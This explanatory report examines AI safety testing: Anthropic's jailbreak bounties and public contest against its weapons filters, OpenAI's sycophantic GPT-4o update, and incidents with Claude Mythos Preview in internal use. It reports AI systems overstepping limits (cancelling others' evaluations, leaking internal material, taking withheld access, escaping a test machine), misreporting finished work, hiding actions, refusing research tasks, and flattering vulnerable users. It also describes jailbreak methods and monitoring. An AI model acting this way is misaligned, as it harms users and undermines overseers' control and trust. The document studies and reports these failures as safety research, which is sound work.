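The safeguard, called Constitutional Classifiers, is a pair of filters meant to stop Anthropic's model Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One filter screens the user's prompt, and the other screens the reply as Claude writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trains both on examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics (the "constitution").

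Anthropic was looking for universal jailbreaks, each a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the company's own paper on the filters, argues that these are the dangerous ones. Making a weapon takes many steps, and someone without training can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so they need reliable help with almost all of the steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The paper uses a somewhat richer version of this model and calls it illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard.

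Willison (2025) was disappointed by this goal, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. His objection is reasonable, since a trained chemist might be stuck on a single step and need only one good answer. Saying that a model has no universal jailbreak is therefore a much narrower claim than saying it has none at all, and the invited attackers did get some harmful information out of the model.

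### The invited attackers

Anthropic ran the first test through the company HackerOne as a bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for the faults they report. About 800 people applied. An earlier Claude model scored the applications for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic invited the 405 highest scorers. Screening for ethics is a reasonable precaution, but it keeps out the people the filters are meant to stop. Most of those invited had some experience of jailbreaking, and a fair number hunted bounties full-time.

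Sharma and colleagues count 183 of the participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the filters blocked them at least three times. Over about two months they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the low end of that range, as "over 3,000 hours". The researchers estimated the hours from usage logs, which they calibrated against reports of time spent from 69 participants, who may have overestimated it.

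Participants knew how the system was built. They tried to get answers to ten questions, and an answer passed if it had at least half the relevant detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the program, they could resubmit a report once after learning which answers had passed. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, none passed on more than five. The researchers also read the highest-scoring answers and found that many matched the grader's keywords but contained little of use.

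One report looked at first like a universal jailbreak. The filter had correctly flagged the reply, but a software error then let through up to 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). Employees who used Claude for their ordinary work would have had little reason to look for such a fault.

The prototype in this test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. Few customers would put up with that, so Anthropic could not have released the prototype as it was, despite its clean record.

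### The open contest

Anthropic then built a more practical version of the filters, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. On 3 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by the new filters.

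The contest had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic first announced prizes on the third day, offering $10,000 to the first entrant to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, entrants could use a different jailbreak at each level to win the smaller prize.

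Four entrants passed all eight. One of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another entrant's jailbreak to be borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Altogether, 13,960 people took part in the contest, holding more than 800,000 chats and spending an estimated total of over 10,000 hours. The figures usually reported, 339 participants and 300,000 chats, cover only people who passed at least one level, according to a footnote in Anthropic's post.

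| | Invited bounty, 2024 | Open contest, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Filters | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Updated version that added about 0.4 percentage points to refusals |
| Participants | 405 invited, 183 active | 13,960, of whom 339 passed a level |
| Length | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | Over 10,000, of which the 339 spent 3,700 |
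| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry per report | Automatic grading on the spot |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

The timing of the successes is perhaps the most useful result. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. If successes had been independent and equally likely on each day, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. The entrants had probably been learning as they went. The late announcement of the prizes may also have contributed, and eight levels take time to get through. If Anthropic had closed the contest after five days, it could have reported that thousands of members of the public had also failed to break the filters.

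### How much openness explains

The contest produced one universal jailbreak and the bounty none, a very small difference that could easily have arisen by chance even if the two groups had been equally good and the filters equally strong. Suppose that attackers in both tests found universal jailbreaks at the same rate, one per 10,000 hours. The bounty, with its 4,720 hours, would still have had a 62% chance of finding none. If only the 3,700 hours of the more successful contestants count, the rate rises to one per 3,700 hours and the chance falls to 28%.

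The filters also probably differed in strength, because a filter that blocks almost half of all harmless conversations will block many attacks too. When Anthropic replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts, the updated design held up better, but Sharma and colleagues warn that nobody had written those prompts to attack the new design. The replay could not show what attacks people would devise against it.

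The contestants also got faster feedback than the bounty hunters. They could have an answer graded immediately and adjust their next attempt, while a bounty hunter wrote a report and usually got one more try. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the contest easier than a real attack, because a criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The grader made some mistakes, but rerunning it would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

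A later bounty is better evidence on openness. In May 2025 Anthropic again invited selected attackers, this time to test updated filters on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for up to $25,000 per universal jailbreak (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) probably describes the same program, since the model and reward match. The filters had the same two-part design as before, with a threshold that would refuse only 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. Across 695,000 queries, participants found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each.

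So attackers in a closed program could break filters of this kind once the filters were lenient enough to use. This comparison is also imperfect, because the attackers could earn more than in 2024 and some had taken part before. But it suggests that the prototype's strictness contributed more to the clean record of 2024 than restricting who could take part did.

Who attacks the filters may matter more than how many people do. Attackers still found one universal jailbreak in 226,000 queries against Anthropic's first redesign of the filters. In a bounty on the next version, nobody found one in 569,000 queries. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that same version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

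Openness probably helped the February contest by drawing in thousands of people, a few of whom were very good at jailbreaking, but nobody can tell from these figures how much it helped. To find out, Anthropic would have to give an invited group and an open one the same filters, questions, feedback and rewards, preferably several times, because a single success by either group would be weak evidence.

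### Why friendly users say little about attackers

Suppose a filter fails on 1 attempt in 10,000, and each attempt is independent. A customer who asks one borderline question will almost certainly not see a failure, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Attackers do better than that in practice because they adapt to each refusal, as the contestants presumably did during those first five days. The rule of three can't reassure a developer here because it covers only more trials of the same kind, and an attacker is looking for a different kind.

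Average results also obscure the few attackers who succeed, and they are the ones who matter. Only about 1 contestant in 40 passed even one level, and 1 in 3,500 passed every level. A developer who looked only at the typical contestant would have concluded that the filters were close to unbreakable.

A measured failure rate can become useless once someone shares a jailbreak. If the winning team had posted its jailbreak on the sixth day and a thousand other contestants had copied it, the share of contestants with a universal jailbreak would have jumped from 1 in 13,960 to about 1 in 14, even though the filters had not changed.

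Neither test measured this kind of spread. A prize for the first success gives people a reason to keep their methods to themselves, and Anthropic asked contestants to follow its rules on responsible disclosure. Participants in its current bounty must also sign a non-disclosure agreement, and *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) forbids them to reveal even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. This secrecy is sensible, since a published jailbreak might work on another model, but it excludes from the test one of the main ways real attacks spread.

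Criminals have no such agreement. In *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник*, Antipov (2026) reported in July that a community of cybercriminals had begun testing and sharing a way around Claude's restrictions, and that a hacker had turned a jailbreak into a commercial service for attacks. Buyers of such a service don't need any skill at jailbreaking.

In real use, a developer can find and investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger its filters, and fix weaknesses it learns of. Anthropic gave up these advantages for the contest, leaving the filters unchanged all week so that contestants had a fixed target. The contest may therefore have made the filters look weaker than they would be in real use. On the other hand, a week is short, and a criminal group could expect to earn far more than $20,000 from a jailbreak that kept working.

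### Later contests

Other organizers have since held public contests, mostly against AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email as well as answer questions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Participants attacked 22 models in four weekly waves and saw immediately whether they had succeeded. The models appeared under false names, and several had not yet been released. A developer can therefore use a public contest to test a model before launch without telling participants which model it is.

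In September 2025 HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered and 217 were active. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. A developer that set only the introductory task would have learned very little about its stronger attackers.

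The largest recent count comes from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent will read, such as a web page. In two main waves over two weeks, 464 participants held 271,588 chats with 13 models and made 8,648 successful attacks, not counting duplicates. About 3% of chats led to a success, an average of nearly 19 successes per participant.

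Anthropic's contest had far more people than the agent contest but produced a single universal jailbreak. Success was defined differently in the two contests, so their counts aren't comparable and don't show that Anthropic's filters are thousands of times stronger. In the agent contest, getting one model to do one forbidden thing counted as a success, whereas a universal jailbreak had to work on all eight questions.

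### What became of the filters

Anthropic kept the filters and continued paying people to attack them. On 22 May 2025 it moved its bounty participants to Claude Opus 4, then a new model. By March 2026 the bounty program was permanent, with rewards of up to $35,000, and accepted participants could attack the same model and filters that customers were using. Anthropic had also begun accepting reports of jailbreaks that people found on social media and public forums, which gives it a chance to learn about the ones that spread.

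Anthropic has also redesigned the filters. The February version judged prompts and replies separately, and further testing showed that attackers could exploit this. The newest version judges each reply together with the prompt that led to it. A check that takes very little computation covers all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a more careful check. The new version flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version.

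Attackers tested the new version for an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which worked on more than five of the eight questions, and no universal jailbreak. The old design had yielded 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 queries, a rate that would have produced between three and four in this test. Finding only one is an improvement, though with numbers this small it could be partly luck. The absence of a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence. The old design had yielded four in 695,000 queries, and at that rate a test of this size would find none about a third of the time, even if the new filters were no better. That calculation also overstates the evidence by treating every attempt as independent, when many came from the same people pursuing the same ideas.

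These bounties covered only questions about weapons of mass destruction. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, also had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that attackers got past them within days of the launch.

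## GPT-4o in April 2025: expert testers, a small user trial and excessive agreement

Unlike Anthropic's attackers, who were looking for faults and knew when they had found one, most chatbot users aren't looking for faults and may even enjoy one such as flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, its chatbot. The updated model praised people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. Some of the company's own experts had felt uneasy about the update before launch, but users in a small A/B test had liked it, and OpenAI launched it based on their reaction.

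### Four checks and a decision

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the launch, gives the fullest account of the review. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI tests many small changes to a model's training separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. Engineers built many candidates this way, and OpenAI eventually released one that employees called HH.

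In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering math, coding, general usefulness and personality. HH generally did well, including on tests of behavior. But no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

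HH was also among the candidates with the best safety scores, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress. A model could pass all of these tests and still tell a well-meaning person that a bad idea is brilliant.

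In the A/B test, OpenAI gave HH to a small number of ChatGPT users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they used the product. OpenAI's account omits the number of users and the length of the trial. Four employees told the Times that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The remaining and least formal check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to each candidate. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. But a member of the team told the Times that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created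 a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results. But if the channel existed before the launch, as the Times's account implies, OpenAI had a clearer warning than "slightly off" suggests.

OpenAI then gave its favorable measurements more weight than its experts' unease. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, was fairly sympathetic. He estimated that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and pointed out that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. A developer that delayed every model somebody found odd might never release one.

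But OpenAI could easily have investigated the unease by taking a few hundred replies from both the old and new versions and counting the fawning ones. If, for illustration, the share had risen from 5% to 15%, 300 replies from each version would have contained about 15 and 45 fawning ones, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

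### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users began complaining right away. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Others reported more serious cases, including one in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) in which ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

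By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Altman wrote on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

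OpenAI has not explained why the public objected so quickly to something the trial users had liked, but the two groups need not have had different tastes. A small minority can cause an outcry without lowering a product's average rating. Someone in the A/B test who disliked a fawning reply could click thumbs-down or leave, and that reaction was averaged with those of everyone who had enjoyed the praise. After the launch, the same person could post a screenshot for thousands of people to laugh at.

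In response to the outcry, OpenAI removed only the most blatantly sycophantic version. It restored a late-March model, known internally as GG, as the default and described it as more balanced. But Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. With GG restored, ChatGPT continued to agree excessively with some people through the spring and summer.

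### Training and testing on the same signal

OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, then gave a more precise explanation in the later post. Late in training, a model goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not blame the new signal alone.

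A thumbs-down rating is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Lambert relayed a suggestion from the researcher John Schulman that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Somebody who asks ChatGPT whether their business plan is any good has a personal stake in the answer that a paid stranger rating it lacks.

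The A/B test also used the ratings as one of its measures. A model that had learned in training to earn thumbs-ups would naturally earn them from trial users too, so the trial could not be an independent check on that part of the training. The test measured users' preferences and daily return separately, but flattery can plausibly improve those as well.

ChatGPT's memory, which stores facts about a user and draws on them later, may have added to the problem. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. An expert testing from a new account has not built up months of stored facts for the model to use. Lambert thought such features were extremely hard to test, because OpenAI would have to invent test users whose histories cover the range of normal use.

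### Failures that users like

Testers usually report a failure because it annoys them. If a failure pleases everyone who encounters it, the chance that any one user reports it is zero. The detection formula then gives 1 − (1 − 0)^n = 0 for any number of users n, so adding participants to a trial doesn't make a report more likely.

The measured averages are misleading, so a larger trial would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose, again for illustration, that users give a thumbs-up to 70% of the old version's rated answers and 72% of the flattering version's. With 1,000 independent ratings of each, the standard error of the difference, a measure of how much the difference varies by chance, is about 2 percentage points, so the result is inconclusive. With 100,000 ratings of each, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, and the flattering version's higher rating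 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The same thing would happen with any measure that rewards flattery.

Experiments support the idea that people reward excessive agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of a chatbot for eight rounds. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

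The researchers could detect the effect on participants' judgment only because they asked about the conflict as well as the chatbot, and had a comparison group. Nobody in the sycophantic group could have reported the effect, because they didn't know what they would have thought after talking to the other version. The effects also held across demographic groups, personalities and attitudes to AI, so OpenAI could not have relied on its own staff to be immune. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version of the work in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. The experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologized.

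Data from real use also support this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe risk was belief distortion, found in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

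The researchers also found users who had accepted a false belief with the chatbot's encouragement and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship or moving house. Most of them kept expressing the belief and showed no regret. The method could detect regret only within the same conversation, so some may have changed their minds later. By then, few would think to go back and click thumbs-down.

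In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails and asked colleagues to look into them. But a support team that sorted its mail into complaints and praise would have classed them as praise, because the senders were delighted.

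### Harm that takes weeks

A trial can miss even an unpleasant effect if the effect takes longer to develop than the trial lasts. Someone who gradually stops confiding in friends won't show the change within three days, and even three months later may not connect it to the chatbot.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic chatbot over several weeks. The conversations consistently made them feel good at the time but did not increase their intellectual humility or their connection to the people around them, whereas support from humans typically increases both. If the researchers had asked only for a rating after each conversation, the chatbot would have scored well every time.

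In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had begun a longer study, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That alone does not show that ChatGPT caused these outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use it more.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) handles this objection somewhat better because it accounts for people's initial well-being. Initial use of an AI companion did not directly predict later well-being, but heavy early use predicted heavy later use, and this continued use was associated with lower well-being. The study is still observational, so something else could have caused both. It does suggest that a developer would have to follow the same people over time, because how heavily they use the product on one occasion does little to predict their later well-being.

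OpenAI also learned little about this type of harm from months of public use, because its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

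The Times's count covers ChatGPT in general, and nobody can tell from it how many of the crises would have happened without the chatbot or how many involved sycophancy. Reporters will also have missed cases. Adam Raine, a teenager, discussed suicide with ChatGPT before his death in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Bing Chat had also turned hostile in long conversations two years earlier.

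### How many vulnerable users a test group contains

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the company's first published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The next table applies these estimates to 3,000 randomly chosen people and to the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that autumn.

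| Signs in a user's conversations in a given week | Share of weekly users | Expected among 3,000 | Expected among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 2.1 | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 4.5 | 1.2 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 4.5 | 1.2 million |

Some users belong in more than one row, so the rows can't be added together. The detection formula gives a random group of 3,000 users an 88% chance of including at least one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about a 99% chance for each of the other two categories.

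But the table counts people in distress rather than bad answers. If, for illustration, the model answered badly in one in ten of the psychosis or mania cases, a group of 3,000 would see 0.2 such failures a week, compared with 56,000 among the weekly users. Someone would also have to recognize the failure, and a person having a delusion is unlikely to object to a chatbot that confirms it.

A company's staff would probably include fewer such cases than a random group of the same size. People in a severe psychotic episode are often too ill to work. An employee who is thinking about suicide has a good reason not to discuss it with a test version if colleagues might read the conversation. The company's employees are adults, whereas Raine was a teenager who had signed up for help with schoolwork. Lambert adds that people at leading AI companies often use clever prompts or special versions of a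 model, so they learn little from their experience about what an average user gets.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change significantly as its methods improve. When a condition is rare, even a good detector flags many people who don't have it. If 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detector caught 80% of them but also flagged 0.03% of everyone else, it would flag about 0.07% of users, and over 40% of those would be false alarms. The detector also misses some people, and some people in distress never mention it to ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and other clinicians who judged the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even careful human review would leave many cases in dispute.

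Far more people may be vulnerable than are in crisis in any one week. Mental-health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. At those rates, a random group of 3,000 would include 150 to 450 such people, but a short trial might end before months of agreement from the model had affected any of them.

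Averages can also hide a model's different treatment of vulnerable people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on ratings from simulated users discussing personal problems such as substance abuse. In one experiment, only 2% of the users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behavior. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change.

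In a trial with 3,000 participants, only 60 people would belong to such a group, and they would give good ratings. The users in the experiment were easy to tell apart because some descriptions implied that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, so the results may exaggerate how readily a model would learn this from real conversations. The experiment still shows why a developer that trains on users' ratings should test specifically on simulated vulnerable users, which exposes no one to harm.

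### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

On 2 May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and announce even subtle updates. "In some cases", it planned to add an alpha phase in which users could opt in to test a model and give feedback before launch.

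The clearest change is that OpenAI now measures sycophancy. It scored responses from GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, gives results for GPT-5's fast version, which answers most questions. On a fixed set of prompts, this version scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying users.

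So a small A/B test can detect sycophancy if someone scores a random sample of the answers. In April, OpenAI needed a different measurement more than it needed more users. The GPT-5 results deserve some caution because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score to train the model. If the training and testing scores miss the same kinds of flattery, the model could have learned to flatter people in those ways.

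OpenAI also changed how it uses feedback and began working on longer-term measures of usefulness, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). In October it added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. It built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so it can learn more from a few hundred of these cases than from a far larger sample of ordinary conversations. It has since started replaying old conversations with new models before launch.

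Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Some outside evidence followed in October, when Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 better at recognizing mental-health problems, but still unable to detect harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

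It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over behavior or held its planned alpha phase. It did block a launch over behavior when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, though the 2025 promise may not have played any part. OpenAI did not mention the opt-in alpha phase in its August or October 2025 posts. Such a phase would have given it written comments from outsiders, which an A/B test does not, but volunteers who like trying new models might well have enjoyed the flattery too.

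OpenAI still counts how often people return, which it considers a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a chatbot that flatters them, so an increase in daily users could come from flattery as well as from usefulness. OpenAI would need its separate sycophancy scores to tell which had caused it.

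## Claude Mythos Preview: what employees' daily use showed that a 24-hour test had not

A better measurement would probably have caught GPT-4o's flattery before launch. Other failures are so rare, or depend so much on how people use a model, that a short test is unlikely to find them. Anthropic ran into several of these in early 2026. Its specialists tested Claude Mythos Preview for a day before the rest of the staff could use it as an agent, and found no reason to withhold it. Over the next six weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents inside the company.

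Nearly all the evidence comes from Anthropic, most of it from the *System Card* (2026). Anthropic could have left things out, but it disclosed enough embarrassing detail to be believable on the main point, that the 24-hour test missed the behavior that later worried the company most.

### The 24-hour check

Anthropic had let employees start using earlier models as soon as evaluations during training suggested that a version was ready. Mythos Preview improved so much during training that the company worried the model might damage internal systems. For the first time, it added a 24-hour check of the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developer intends. During the check, only a small group could use the model, and Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code, which let a model run programs and edit files by itself.

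Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, another AI model played the user in invented situations and looked for bad behavior. In another, the team replayed a week of real prompts that employees had given to coding agents and monitored what the new model did. Researchers also checked whether the model was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. Research leaders reviewed the combined results before Anthropic lifted the restriction.

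The team found no evidence that the model had a consistent aim contrary to Anthropic's intentions. The model refused to help steal its weights even under pressure, and in one test it told the user about a malicious instruction instead of following it. Among other faults, it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had not, and it was better than its predecessor at doing a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead, and Anthropic made the first version available to employees on 24 February.

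The test's main finding was probably correct. Even after the later incidents, Anthropic does not believe any version it tested was pursuing a hidden goal. But a model can still do a lot of damage while pursuing a harmless goal, and the test was much less informative about that risk.

### What employees' use turned up

Employees soon used Mythos Preview for research, security work and training other models. Some of these tasks would have taken a human specialist hours or days, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Nearly all the significant incidents, including all the most severe ones, involved earlier versions of the model, which lacked some of the most effective training improvements.

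Most of the incidents involved reckless overreach on an assigned task. Anthropic calls an action reckless when the model appears to ignore common sense or an explicit safety limit, and doesn't use the word to describe the model's reasoning. In one case, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. It stopped all similar evaluations, including those of other employees, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, while preparing code for an employee, it posted internal technical material on a public website, which the employee had not wanted. In several cases, it obtained access that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

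In rare cases, earlier versions took actions they appeared to recognize as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic investigated and is fairly confident that even these actions were attempts to finish the assigned task.

One incident came from a behavioral test rather than daily work. A simulated user asked an earlier version of the model to break out of a closed test computer and send the researcher a message. The model succeeded, then published details of its success online without being asked. Anthropic was still running tests like this while employees used the model, so the company can't credit daily use with everything it learned in those weeks.

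Employees' own comments described milder problems. They liked the model, and their main complaint about the final version was that it kept going when it should have waited for a person. They had found that earlier versions used too much jargon, refused some research tasks too readily, and tended to mention requests that nobody had made. People are much more likely to notice problems like these as they work than one dishonest step among thousands.

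Anthropic relied on software to find rare failures. Its monitoring covered most agentic use, and researchers read about 50 of the most suspicious trajectories each week. They found several of the most serious incidents this way, as well as some dishonesty that nobody had otherwise noticed. They would have found very little by reading trajectories at random. At 50 a week, they would have read 300 in six weeks, with only a 3% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 trajectory in 10,000.

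Models sometimes learn to earn rewards in training by cheating. By the time Anthropic first gave employees access, it had seen cheating that loosely resembled the later incidents, but it couldn't tell how the behavior would carry over to real work. A review of several hundred thousand training transcripts found attempts to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of them. Employees' use showed how much trouble the behavior could cause on real systems with real permissions.

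In every test that isolated the model's choices from its abilities, all versions of Mythos Preview looked less risky than Claude Opus 4.6, the previous model. But because Mythos Preview was so capable, employees gave it harder tasks, broader permissions and less supervision. Anthropic compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. For example, if reckless actions became half as common per task but employees assigned four times as many unsupervised tasks, incidents would double. A test under fixed conditions would show only the lower rate per task.

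In response, Anthropic changed the model's training several times and kept using it, whereas OpenAI paused a long-running model after problems in internal use. Anthropic thought the risk had been manageable but wrote that "this kind of surprise sets a concerning precedent". It had found these failures by letting them happen on its own systems, which is acceptable for canceled evaluations but would be terrible for failures that can't be undone.

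### Why a day was too short

Anthropic gave three reasons why the 24-hour test missed problems that employees later found in daily use. The automated auditor had trouble simulating very long sessions, and the team would have needed many such sessions because many of the worst behaviors were rare. The small group of testers could not give the model work as varied as employees later did. With only 24 hours, the team also concentrated on the most blatant failures.

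The lack of variety is hard to fix because Anthropic ran the check to learn more about the model before exposing most employees and systems to it, and those employees and systems would have provided the variety. Extending the check to a week with the same small group would have produced more sessions of much the same kind.

The model may also have recognized the tests as tests. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral test suite, researchers found evidence in the model's internal activity that it was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic thinks this share is low enough for the tests to remain informative, and did not list such suspicion among the reasons for the miss. Still, the model might have behaved better in some of those transcripts than it would in real work, a problem that employees' genuine tasks largely avoid.

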